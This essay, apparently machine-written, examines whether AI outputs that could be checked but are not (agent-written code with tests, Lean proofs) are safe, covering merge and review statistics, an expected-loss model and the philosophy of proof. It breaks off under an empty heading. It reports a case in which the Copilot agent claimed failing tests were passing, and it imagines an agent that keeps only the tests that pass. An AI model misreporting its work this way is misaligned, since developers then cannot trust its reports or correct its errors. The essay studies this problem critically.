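# Does being checkable make AI outputs safe if nobody checks them?

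## Checkable outputs, checked outputs and safeguards

An output is checkable, or verifiable, if some procedure would show whether it is correct. Much of what people now ask AI systems to produce is checkable. Someone can run a program, go through a proof line by line, look up a citation or redo an analysis, but often nobody does. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI agents can write more in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify software has not kept pace. People therefore rely on a growing amount of work that someone could check but no one has. They disagree about whether the possibility of a check is itself a reason to believe that work, and about whether it protects them when the work is wrong.

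Suppose a company asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits code with little supervision) for a function that computes interest on overdue invoices. The agent delivers the function with a file of twelve tests, short programs that each run the function on one input and compare the result with the expected one. For example, one test might check that a $1,000 invoice, thirty days late at 1% a month, gives $10 in interest. Running all twelve would take a few seconds, but the developer finds the file reassuring and puts the function into the billing system without running anything.

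AI agents' code is sometimes merged without any automated checks. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. Many projects also use continuous integration, a service that automatically runs tests on every change. Even so, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that occasional contributors merged 19.1% of their agents' pull requests before any automated check had run, compared with 11.2% for projects' core developers.

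Test suites also don't always test the code that changed. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Of those that changed program code, 50.4% changed no tests. A project's older tests may already exercise the new code, and they ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the merged Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. Only 22.5% of the Python pull requests in which agents changed tests gained any coverage from those changes, and most of the others added tests that exercised some other part of the program. These figures overstate a little how well the code was tested, because a line counts as covered once a test runs it, even if the test wouldn't detect a wrong result.

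### Three grades

An output is checkable in principle if a procedure exists that would settle whether it is correct, however much money, time or skill that takes. It is checkable in practice if someone has the money, time and skill to run the procedure. It is checked if someone has run the procedure on it and the people who rely on the output can see the result. The invoice function is checkable in practice but unchecked.

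Fewer outputs are checkable, even in principle, than one might expect. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an attempt to build runnable checks for several kinds of text, after two reviewers objected that "checkable via code" is not the same as verifiable. Every field had some such checks, but outside code and mathematics they applied to few items. Most public comments cited no legal authority that could be looked up, and most press releases gave no figure that could be checked against a company filing.

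Whether an output is checkable in practice depends partly on how the tool presents it. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks typical of regulated financial firms on four AI models and calculated how much of the output a person would still have to inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1%. When the tool stated no confidence in its answers, the share was 100%, because a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the share fell to about 49%, though the 1% limit then held in only 17 of 20 configurations. Less of the output needed checking even though the tool was slightly less accurate, getting 94.8% of items right against 96.2% before. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real filings, so an actual firm would probably have to check more.

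Readers often can't tell by looking at an output whether anyone has checked it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted research in economic theory, compares three outputs and finds that the most finished-looking one was the least verified. A language model can easily write fluent, well-structured prose around a claim, whether or not anyone has tested it. The twelve tests in the billing example similarly look to the developer like evidence of a check.

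### Reviews, proofs and kernels

Besides testing, the usual check on software is code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it is merged and can ask for corrections or reject it. How often agents' work gets this review depends on what one counts. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the average project merges 34.5% of its agents' pull requests with no human review, compared with 30.5% of those written by people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds a recorded review on 71% of agents' pull requests, but 58% of those reviews were done by AI systems alone, so only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests have a human reviewer on record. The two studies use different samples, and the first averages over projects while the second pools pull requests. People also read code without leaving a comment. If the only human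 reader is the person who gave the agent its task, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* leaves open whether that person is an independent reviewer or an author rereading their own work.

Tests and reviews only sample a program's behaviour, but a formal proof, a derivation in which each step follows from stated rules, can establish a property for every possible input. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by a developer of the proof assistant Lean, describes an AI agent that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The proof covers every compression level and any input below about a gigabyte, which no number of tests could do.

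A proof assistant is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The final decision is made by its kernel, which Lean's manual describes as a minimal program that only checks proofs. The person, automation or language model searching for a proof can be unreliable, because the kernel will reject a bad step. Keeping the kernel small allows experts to inspect it, but they can still miss bugs. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that had let a malicious program pass off a false statement as proved.

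### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim, the artefact and the verdict in a check. The claim is what the author asserts. The artefact is what the checking tool is given, such as a program, a formal theorem or a statistical script. The verdict is what the tool reports about the artefact.

In the billing example, the claim is that the function charges the interest set in the customers' contracts, the artefact is the function with its test file, and the verdict would have been "12 passed" if anyone had run the tests. Suppose the contracts allow ten days' grace and the agent overlooked this. The error would then be in both the function and the tests, which would expect $10 in interest on an invoice that should bear $6.67. All twelve tests would pass and the verdict would be correct about the artefact, but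 the company would overcharge its customers. This is why Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests are not independent evidence when the same AI has written both the tests and the code.

A good tool gives a reliable verdict on an artefact, but it can't check whether the artefact matches the original claim. Eigner and colleagues give the example of the statement that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Lean refuted the statement when 0.37 was read as an exact number and proved it when 0.37 was read as a rounded one. Both verdicts are sound, but only the author of the statement can know which reading was intended. Lean's manual likewise tells users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means.

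### Belief and protection

Someone about to use the invoice function can ask whether they may believe it is correct and whether they are protected if it is wrong. The first question is about justification, which is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. The second is about safeguards, which are anything that makes harm less likely or less severe than it would otherwise be. The answers can differ. A developer who knows that 95 in 100 such functions have turned out right may reasonably believe in this one, but has no protection if it is one of the other five. A company that refunds every overcharge within a day limits the damage without having to judge whether the function is correct.

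A simple model shows what an unused check contributes to protection:

Expected loss = e × H × (1 − c × d × r)

Here e is the chance that the output contains an error, and H is the harm the error causes if nobody stops it. The other three terms describe the check: c is the chance that someone runs it before the output is used, d is the chance that it then catches the error, and r is the chance that someone acts on the finding. The product of c, d and r is the chance that an existing error is stopped in time. With e at 5% and H at $100,000, the loss is as follows.

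| Situation | c | d | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect check that nobody runs | 0% | 100% | 100% | $5,000 |
| A good check, run one time in ten | 10% | 80% | 100% | $4,600 |
| A perfect check, run one time in ten | 10% | 100% | 100% | $4,500 |
| A good check, always run | 100% | 80% | 100% | $1,000 |
| A good check, always run, half its findings ignored | 100% | 80% | 50% | $3,000 |

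Because the three terms multiply, if any one of them is zero, the other two make no difference. When c is zero, the loss is $5,000 however good the check is. When c is small, improving the check helps little. Replacing a good check with a perfect one saves $100, while running the good one twice as often would save $400. Always running the good check saves $4,000 per output compared with never running it, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that, at least if the person who pays for the check would also bear the loss.

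Whether to believe that a function is correct depends on its chance of error, e, and a check changes e only through its result. Of 1,000 such functions, 50 are wrong. A check with a detection rate, d, of 80% and no false alarms catches 40 of them and passes 960 functions, 10 of which are wrong, so a function that has passed has about a 1% chance of error. An unchecked function still has a 5% chance of error, even if a test file for it exists. That may be low enough for belief, but it still means an expected loss of $5,000.

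None of the three terms is easy to estimate. Strictly, c is the chance that someone checks a faulty output. If people mostly check what looks suspicious, c is higher than the average checking rate, unless faulty outputs look as good as the rest.

How often a reviewer's judgement is right is a poor measure of d. With e at 5%, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. Wang and colleagues nevertheless define verifiability as the expected agreement between the user's judgement and the truth. Length also lowers d. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) shows that when a reviewer can check only a fixed number of claims, a pass is weaker evidence the longer the document is. If one claim is false and the reviewer picks five at random, judging each correctly, d is 50% in a document of ten claims and 5% in a document of a hundred.

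*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* describes a pull request in which the Copilot agent reported that all tests were passing when they were still failing. After several more attempts, the developer accepted the change with two checks still failing.

An unused check can protect only indirectly, in three ways. It can lower e, if the producer takes more care because someone might look. An agent, or a firm selling one, that halved its error rate for this reason would cut the loss to $2,500 with c still at zero. The check can also be used later. If the harm builds up evenly over a year of billing and an accountant runs an adequate test after three months, H falls to $25,000. Or someone else can use it, such as another company that runs the tests on the same function and publishes the failure in time. All three depend on what people do or expect, rather than on any change in the test file.

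### Four positions

The most permissive view is that people may believe and rely on an output nobody has checked, as long as anyone could expose an error in it. A stricter view is that an output is unsupported until someone checks it, however easy the check would be. An intermediate view is that a track record can stand in for a check, so that earlier outputs that did well when checked lend support to unchecked outputs from the same system.

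The remaining position is that machines, rather than people, should check every output before anyone uses it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. It describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and people read only the specifications, which state precisely what each program is supposed to do.

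## The view that the possibility of checking is enough

The best support for this view comes from mathematics, where people believe results because they can be checked, even though nobody checks them in full. Supporters can argue that the same applies to AI outputs such as a function with a test file or a theorem with a written proof. On their view, anyone who doubts the output can check it, so requiring everyone to do so would be wasteful.

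### Verifiable theorems and unwritten derivations

Poincaré (1917), in *Dernières pensées*, held that a theorem must be verifiable. He reasoned that people are finite and can only verify statements about finite numbers, so a theorem about infinitely many numbers has to break up into such statements. For example, the theorem that the prime numbers never run out means that, whatever number someone picks, there is a larger prime. For 13, one finds 17 at once, but for a number with a billion digits the search could take years. Whoever states the theorem asserts that every such check would succeed, though nobody will ever do them all. For the hard checks, Poincaré requires only that one can imagine someone "rich enough and mad enough" to hire assistants to do them.

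Poincaré meant this as an account of what theorems mean, and he was defending it against followers of Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, who accepted objects that no finite number of words could define. Ernst Zermelo had proved that the points of space can be well-ordered, which means arranged so that every collection of them has a first member. Poincaré imagines sceptics challenging Zermelo's supporters to arrange the points this way, or at least to show that someone with enough time and patience could. The supporters can't, because the number of steps is infinite, so the sceptics conclude that the theorem is meaningless, false or at any rate unproved.

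But a verifiable statement can still be false. For example, "There is no prime above 13" is false, yet it is as easy to check as its opposite. Mathematicians have reason to believe a theorem because of its proof, and Poincaré adds that the purpose of the proof is to make the rich man's madness unnecessary. By his argument, then, people can skip checking instances only when someone has a proof and has followed it.

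In the billing example, saying that the function charges the right interest on every invoice amounts to saying that every possible test would pass. The agent's twelve tests are twelve of the checks the rich man might pay for. Because someone can run them, the claim has a definite meaning, and a company and a customer who disagree about it can settle the matter. Poincaré thought mathematicians usually agree for this reason, since everyone accepts the result of a verification. But the company has nothing equivalent to the proof, so it has no reason yet to expect the tests to pass.

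When an AI system also supplies the proof, the open question is whether anyone has followed it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) applies Poincaré's passage to a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. The proof runs to 166 pages and came with 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote, nobody was publicly known to have read it in full, though people presumably still can. Gamburd expects AI systems to produce proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime, because their training rewards proofs that the checker accepts, whether or not a person could understand them. Nobody could then rely on the possibility of a human check.

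Proofs published by human authors also leave out many formal steps. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted a paper that strictly follows this definition. On the philosopher Jody Azzouni's view, such papers can still settle a question because an ordinary proof indicates a formal derivation that a machine could check, even though nobody writes the derivation out. This would explain why mathematicians agree so readily about proofs that no machine could check as written.

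Many mathematicians hold a similar view, that a proof is rigorous if someone could turn it into a formal one by routine steps. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls this view almost an orthodoxy and finds it stronger than its critics suppose, though it depends on an account of how mathematicians judge rigour that evidence about their practice could disprove. Carl and Koepke, in *Interpreting Naproche*, offer some support for Azzouni with software that automatically turns simple proofs in ordinary language into formal derivations. Harder proofs, however, often leave gaps that take new ideas to fill.

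Few people have wanted to see the full derivation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. According to Gamburd, Haken told a congress two years later that the computer could print the whole proof, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?"

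A text can only indicate a derivation if there is one. When trained mathematicians write "it is easy to see that", they have usually seen that it is true, and colleagues would probably notice if it were false. A language model can write the same phrase where no derivation exists, and a reader can't tell the difference without following the argument. So Azzouni's view supports belief in a proof that competent people have read, even if none of them formalised it, but gives much less support to belief in an AI-written proof that nobody has read. People also had a good excuse for leaving derivations unwritten, because writing them took too long. That excuse no longer holds where an AI system can write the derivation and run it through a proof assistant.

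### Arguments that convince whoever reads them

A different defence of unused checks starts from a puzzle about which arguments mathematicians accept. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, discusses the Miller–Rabin test, a quick way to find out whether a large number n is prime. It looks for witnesses, smaller numbers that a short calculation shows to be incompatible with n being prime. A prime has no witnesses. If n isn't prime, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses, so someone who draws k of them at random misses every witness with a probability of at most

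(1/4)^k

With fifteen draws, the random test has less than a one in a billion chance of error. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of certain algebraic structures, has a proof of around 10,000 pages. No one person has been able to follow all of it, and some of its steps are almost certainly invalid. Mathematicians accept this proof but don't count the random test as a proof.

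Easwaran's explanation is that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert would be convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. A report of a Miller–Rabin primality test fails this condition even if every calculation is correct, because the reader has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a non-prime n may fail to reveal that n isn't prime, so a dishonest author could often find a hundred of them and present them as random draws.

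Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objects that random arguments are also transferable on any suitable definition, because a sceptical reader can run the test again with her own numbers. Easwaran had already considered this and replied that such a reader would be producing fresh evidence, like a scientist who repeats an experiment, whereas a reader of an ordinary proof goes through the author's own argument. On either account, a doubtful reader has to do some work before she has a reason to be convinced.

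Transferability suits AI outputs better than any other idea in this group, because it doesn't depend on trusting the source. Easwaran points out that a mathematician can learn from someone she doesn't trust, provided she already accepts the premises and sees for herself that each step follows. An AI system can be that untrusted source. He grants that most readers skip most of the steps, but gives a good reason to want checkable arguments anyway. If every argument is available to the community, later mathematicians can find old mistakes when standards of rigour rise, and nobody has to acknowledge a special authority.

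These are benefits to a community over time. An individual reader gets her own reason to believe a proof only once she has considered it. Until then she relies on other people. Easwaran accepts that mathematicians do this outside their own fields, as when a topologist borrows a result from algebra. The topologist can reasonably suppose that some algebraists have worked through the proof, but someone who borrows an AI-written proof on the day the system produces it can't suppose that anyone has. Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians ought to insist on transferability, since his main aim is to describe what they accept.

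His point about hand-picked numbers applies to AI-written tests. The developer in the billing example can check the results of the agent's twelve tests by running them herself, but she has to trust the agent about how it chose them. Suppose the function charges the wrong interest on one invoice in ten. Twelve tests on randomly chosen invoices would all pass about 28% of the time. If the agent had dropped every test that failed and kept twelve that passed, those twelve would pass every time she ran them.

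Many AI outputs contain no argument that a reader could follow and be convinced by. When an agent reports that it ran an experiment or read forty documents and found nothing unusual, the reader can at best repeat the work. Easwaran treats computer proofs as borderline cases, because a reader can inspect and rerun the code but doesn't follow the whole chain of reasoning. Thomas Hales used a computer for part of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years of review, the *Annals of Mathematics* accepted only the part that didn't depend on the computer.

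### Default trust and opaque machines

A reader who hasn't followed an argument may still be entitled to take someone's word for it. Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, starts from memory. Descartes had noted that someone can know that the last link in a long deduction connects with the first while only remembering having gone over the links between. Burge argues that this person can still know the conclusion a priori, meaning on grounds that don't rest on observation. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma relies on the proof, and doesn't first have to show that her memory is reliable. According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge holds that communication likewise preserves a belief's justification without adding to it, and that the justification doesn't depend on how reliable the process is.

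This leads Burge to what he calls the Acceptance Principle. Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, formulates it as the principle that a person is entitled to accept an intelligible proposition that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The hearer need not investigate the speaker or look for independent evidence. If the speaker knows something a priori, the hearer can also come to know it a priori just by accepting it. Graham raises three doubts about Burge's attempt to justify the principle a priori.

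If the principle covered AI outputs, it would entitle people to accept most of them, since most are intelligible and worded as true, whether or not anyone could check them. A person who accepts an uncheckable remark about a stranger's childhood has the same default entitlement as one who accepts a theorem. The principle therefore gives checkable outputs no special standing, and defending them in particular takes a further argument. It also presupposes that the speaker has a justification to pass on. If a language model has guessed an answer, there is no knowledge for the reader to inherit. Evidence that such answers are often wrong would count as a stronger reason not to accept them.

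Burge (1998) extended his account to computers, and Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask how far that account applies, starting with the four colour theorem. Appel and Haken had reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which took a computer more than a month to go through. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who believed the result was relying on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true claims, so the theorem was known only in the way experimental results are. Burge disagreed. He held that the program did what Appel and Haken would have done by hand, and that they could have said at any moment which case it was working on and how. They could therefore rely on it much as they relied on memory, as long as they had no reason to think it was malfunctioning.

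Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent, and they argue that neural networks are not. They imagine a network that has learned from examples to recognise which graphs can be coloured with four colours, and has never made a mistake in testing. In about a minute, it reports that all 1,834 cases pass. Its engineers understand how they trained it, but nobody knows what procedure it follows to classify a graph. Its record gives mathematicians a strong inductive reason to believe the theorem, but Duede and Davey think this is not enough for mathematical knowledge. Burge had described a similar case, in which a mathematical genius is usually right but gives explanations no one can understand.

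Duede and Davey's remedy for opaque systems is to check their outputs. In 2023 researchers had a language model write programs that searched for cap sets, collections of points in a grid in which no three add up to zero. One program found a set of 512 points, where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians could easily check the set, so it didn't matter that no one understood how the model had arrived at the program. Where a proof is too long for people to check, Duede and Davey propose that the system write it in a strict format and that a transparent proof-checker check it step by step. They hold that if the checker finds no errors, people know the theorem a priori, even though no one has read the proof or could.

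Duede and Davey give people a reason not to read proofs, but this doesn't support the permissive view, because someone still has to run the checker. Until someone does, the user has only whatever inductive grounds the system's record provides, just as if the system had merely said that it had found a proof.

Their argument also raises the question of whom the checker must be transparent to. Appel and Haken had designed their own procedure, but someone who uses Lean without having looked at its kernel depends on the experts who have, and is closer to an ordinary hearer than to Appel and Haken. Such a user's trust is still reasonable, but only while there is no sign of a fault. The kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 gave users a reason to run doubtful proofs through the corrected version.

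### Staying ready to check

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker thinks that a general right to believe what one hears would permit gullibility. In her view, hearers must stay alert for signs of trouble, such as a speaker's insincerity or ignorance of the subject, but need not investigate every claim. In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that people have a capacity for this, which they call epistemic vigilance. It involves judging how trustworthy a source is and how believable its message is.

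Philip Pettit's notion of virtual control applies a similar idea to action. A rider who lets the reins hang loose most of the time still controls the horse, so long as she is ready to pull them if it leaves the path. On this account, an unused check can be a safeguard because the person able to run it would do so if something went wrong.

The model of expected loss shows how much this could be worth, since c depends only on how often someone checks the faulty outputs. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 functions are wrong and each error costs $100,000. Suppose also that 45 of the wrong functions and none of the good ones look odd to an alert developer, who tests only those that look odd. She tests 4.5% of the functions, yet c is 90%. If her tests catch 80% of errors and she acts on every finding, the expected loss per function falls from $5,000 to $1,400. She would have to test 900 functions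 at random to get the same protection.

Suppose that only 5 of the 50 wrong functions look odd. The developer is as alert and willing to test as before, but c is 10% and the expected loss is $4,600. Her willingness to test does little to reduce the loss because she sees no reason to test most of the wrong functions.

AI-written work is often closer to the second case. People who don't know a subject tend to hesitate, misuse its terms or contradict themselves, which a listener can notice. A language model's fluent output often has no such signs. Even a careful developer would need to have the contracts in mind to notice that the billing function had left out the ten days' grace. Designers can add some of the missing signs by requiring sources and a confidence score for each item, as in Ahuja's document tools. But a confidence score helps only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

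A person who is willing to check an output also needs to be able to tell when it is wrong. People often turn to an AI system because they lack the skill to do a task themselves, which makes it hard for them to spot mistakes. Someone who can't read Lean may be willing to inspect the formal statement of a theorem but have no idea whether it matches the original. They can ask an expert, but only if something prompts them to. Otherwise someone else has to be ready to check, and the reader needs some reason to think that this person exists and is paying attention.

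Whether the possibility of checking is enough also depends on how much time there is to correct an error. When customers notice a billing error on their first invoice, the company can still refund them. An agent that deletes a database or sends a thousand payments may finish before anyone sees what it is doing. Even when each action is slow enough to stop, one person may be supervising more agents than they can follow.

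People can also easily say they are willing to check, but this willingness is hard to observe, because someone who is ready to step in and someone who has stopped paying attention both do nothing while all goes well. A company could test its developers by slipping known faults into some of the agent's functions and counting how many the developers stop before release. If they stopped only 4 of 50 realistic faults, their willingness to check would be giving the company very little control.

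## The view that only a performed check counts

On the strictest of the four positions, an output has no support until someone has checked it, no matter how easy the check would be or how willing people are to run it. Most of the arguments for this view come from mathematicians and computer scientists who object to proofs that nobody reads. They rely on a distinction from the theory of knowledge, usually without naming it.

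### Having grounds and believing on them

Someone has propositional justification for a claim if she has good grounds to believe it, whether or not she uses them. She has doxastic justification if she believes the claim because of those grounds. Suppose two jurors hear the same strong evidence that a defendant is guilty. Both come to believe it, one because of the evidence and the other because he dislikes the defendant's face. Both have propositional justification, but only the first juror's belief is doxastically justified.

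Someone who owns a proof but hasn't read it is worse off than the second juror, who at least heard the evidence. If the proof is valid, she could find good grounds for the theorem by reading it, and on a broad definition that gives her propositional justification. On a narrower definition, which counts only what she has already taken in, she lacks even that. If the proof has a gap, it gives her no grounds on either definition. Because she hasn't read it, she would believe the theorem just as firmly whether or not the proof was valid, so her belief must rest on something other than the proof's argument.

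The developer in the billing example is in the same position. The test file would have reassured her just as much if the seventh test failed whenever anyone ran it. Looking at the file might not help, because people can read a page without taking it in. A check gives someone doxastic justification only if a bad output would probably have changed their mind.

This distinction doesn't show that believing an unchecked output is unreasonable. The owner of the proof may have other grounds for believing it, such as the author's reputation. The strict view depends on the further claim that such grounds aren't good enough unless somebody has checked the output.

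### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

In the 1970s many computer scientists hoped to make software reliable by proving programs correct, much as mathematicians prove theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that these computer scientists had misunderstood mathematics. They held that a proof is a message to other mathematicians, who come to believe a theorem through what they do with it. The author tries it out on colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Readers who accept it put it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own proofs. In an earlier version of the paper, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis list seven such steps, from reading to connection with other theorems, and concede that very few theorems go through all of them.

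Reuse matters because it gives a false theorem more chances to contradict something. In 1964 Paul Cohen proved a result in set theory using forcing, a new technique that hardly any logicians understood. Others then restated it in algebraic terms and found new uses for it. By 1976, according to the earlier version, half of a random selection of papers from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* depended on it.

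Most theorems never get this treatment. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignored. By their standard, much of the published literature has little more support than the invoice function.

They also admit that careful readers miss errors. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though both had strong reason to look for one. A third group later produced a proof that agreed with the Americans. One of the first two proofs must have been wrong, so even a check that is performed may catch few errors.

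De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs could never go through this process. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read such a proof, tell a friend about it or borrow an idea from it. The programmer would know the code met its specification, but not how it would behave outside the limits the specification assumed. He might also become careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because they expected every program to be verified.

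De Millo and colleagues' main prediction, that the message would never read "VERIFIED" for any real program, failed. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a realistic compiler for the C language that came with a machine-checked proof in 2005. In the same year Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four colour theorem in about 60,000 lines of Rocq, another proof assistant. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, concludes that the 1979 paper was too pessimistic, though right to doubt that success with toy programs would carry over smoothly to real systems. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proving is a social activity but see no conflict with formal verification.

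Part of the argument still holds despite this failure. People state what they want from a program informally, and a specification is formal, so someone has to translate one into the other informally. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that the guarantee of a machine check stops exactly where formal methods meet something outside them. It adds that the problem has grown because the number of certified claims no longer depends on how many people are willing to produce them.

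### Specification, regress and utility

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with Lean proofs. A month later DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, revived their old thesis to criticize the release. They argue that AI systems have made proofs almost effortless to produce, while the attention needed to read them is as scarce as ever. They raise three objections to mass-produced proofs, which they call specification, regress and utility.

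The objection about specification concerns the step from claim to artefact, here the translation of a conjecture into formal definitions. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

V − E + F = 2

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had assumed that solids have no holes or cavities, and mathematicians took another century to arrive at a definition that said so. An AI system that gets a definition slightly wrong can produce a flawless proof of a different or trivial statement. DeMillo and Lipton say that readers of OpenAI's manuscripts had to spend days on the definitions before they could turn to the proofs.

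This is a good reason for a person to read the definitions, but not a reason to read the whole proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) proposes dividing the work this way, with a person checking the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checking the long, mechanical part. The division works well when a theorem uses standard definitions that many people have already examined, but less well when an AI system has written hundreds of new ones. DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they add, much as they predicted in 1979, that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

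Regress is the problem of who checks the checker. Anyone who relies on Lean also relies on its kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that reading a program's code can't show that it is safe, because the tools that compile it may be compromised. They report that Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and that a separately written checker missed the error too. They also include the language model's reasoning among the things a reader has to trust, which is a mistake because the kernel rejects a bad step whoever proposed it.

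The rest of the regress is real, but it applies to human readers as well. Nobody had checked the mathematicians who accepted Kempe's proof. If a check counted only after someone had checked the checker, no check would ever count, including the social process that DeMillo and Lipton prefer. It is more useful to ask how likely a false result is to get through. Suppose a checker has a 1% chance of accepting a faulty proof. If a second checker is just as good and fails independently, the chance that both accept it is 0.01%. If the second shares half of the first one's blind spots, the chance is about 0.5%, so a separately written checker can add much less protection than it seems to.

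Under the heading of utility, DeMillo and Lipton grant that the definitions are right and the checker is perfect, and ask what use an unreadable proof would be. They value a proof because other people can learn its techniques and apply them elsewhere, whereas a machine's verdict conveys a single bit of information. They conclude that an unreadable proof doesn't function as a proof. Their argument gives no reason to doubt the theorem, though it may be a fair complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians.

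DeMillo and Lipton describe a check that would satisfy them. They challenge AI developers to pick one theorem and send someone to present it at an American Mathematical Society meeting and answer questions from the floor. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks at its meetings, without vouching for the results. Near the end of their essay, DeMillo and Lipton concede that Lean verification is one of several grounds for rational belief, a much milder position than most of the essay suggests.

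### Proofs that nobody can survey

Tymoczko, whose view of the four colour theorem Burge rejected, gave the classic statement of what a machine's verdict leaves out. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), he proposed three criteria for a proof. It must be convincing, meaning it can persuade a rational person; surveyable, meaning members of the mathematical community can go through it; and formalisable, meaning its conclusion follows from its premises by logic alone.

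He thought that Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem failed the second criterion because nobody could go through the computer's work on the individual cases, even though people could follow the proof's strategy. He therefore compared the theorem to an experimental result. He also asked what mathematicians would do if a supercomputer reported a proof, too long for anyone to understand, that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. Many people who trust computers with map colouring would probably suspect a fault in the machine.

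Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A student who can't follow a proof hasn't refuted it, so mathematicians have no right to reject a proof just because they find it hard. Gonthier's formal version sharpened the dispute because it made an error in the theorem far less likely but the argument no easier to survey.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, applies a stricter standard to Lean in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the website Proofs and Prompts. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He says he won't know that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He follows Descartes, who refused to accept anything he could still doubt. Friedman borrows the example of the claim that a straight line meets a circle in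 at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third point fails, and the failure convinces them. Lean can reject every bad step, as a sceptic would, but the person who reads its certificate hasn't tried to refute anything.

In the terms used above, Friedman wants doxastic justification that comes from the argument itself. His standard is coherent but very demanding. He admits that Descartes' degree of doubt is impractical in most of life, and even in mathematics it would mean that nobody knows a theorem they borrowed from another field. He also allows for reasonable belief without knowledge, which is all most users of AI outputs need.

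Gamburd distinguishes a demonstration, which shows someone why a statement is true, from a certificate, which can make the statement certain without showing why. He grants that mathematicians accept unchecked results every day, but he likens these to promissory notes, because the demonstration exists and anyone with the training could ask to see it. He compares belief in a proof that no one could read in a lifetime to an article of faith. For him, the turning point would come when a journal publishes such a proof, it wins a prize and other mathematicians build on it.

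Gamburd is less strict than he sounds. He treats a readable but unread proof as a promissory note, which gives some weight to the possibility of a check. But the note is worthless if the proof doesn't contain a demonstration, and nobody knows whether an AI-written proof contains one until somebody reads it.

His distinction also depends on what counts as reading. A thousand people who each checked a hundred lines a day could get through the 616,000 lines of Lean for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in about a week. Each would have checked 616 lines, and none could explain why the theorem is true. They would have done the same checking as the kernel, more slowly and probably with more mistakes.

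### Knowledge that people take from others

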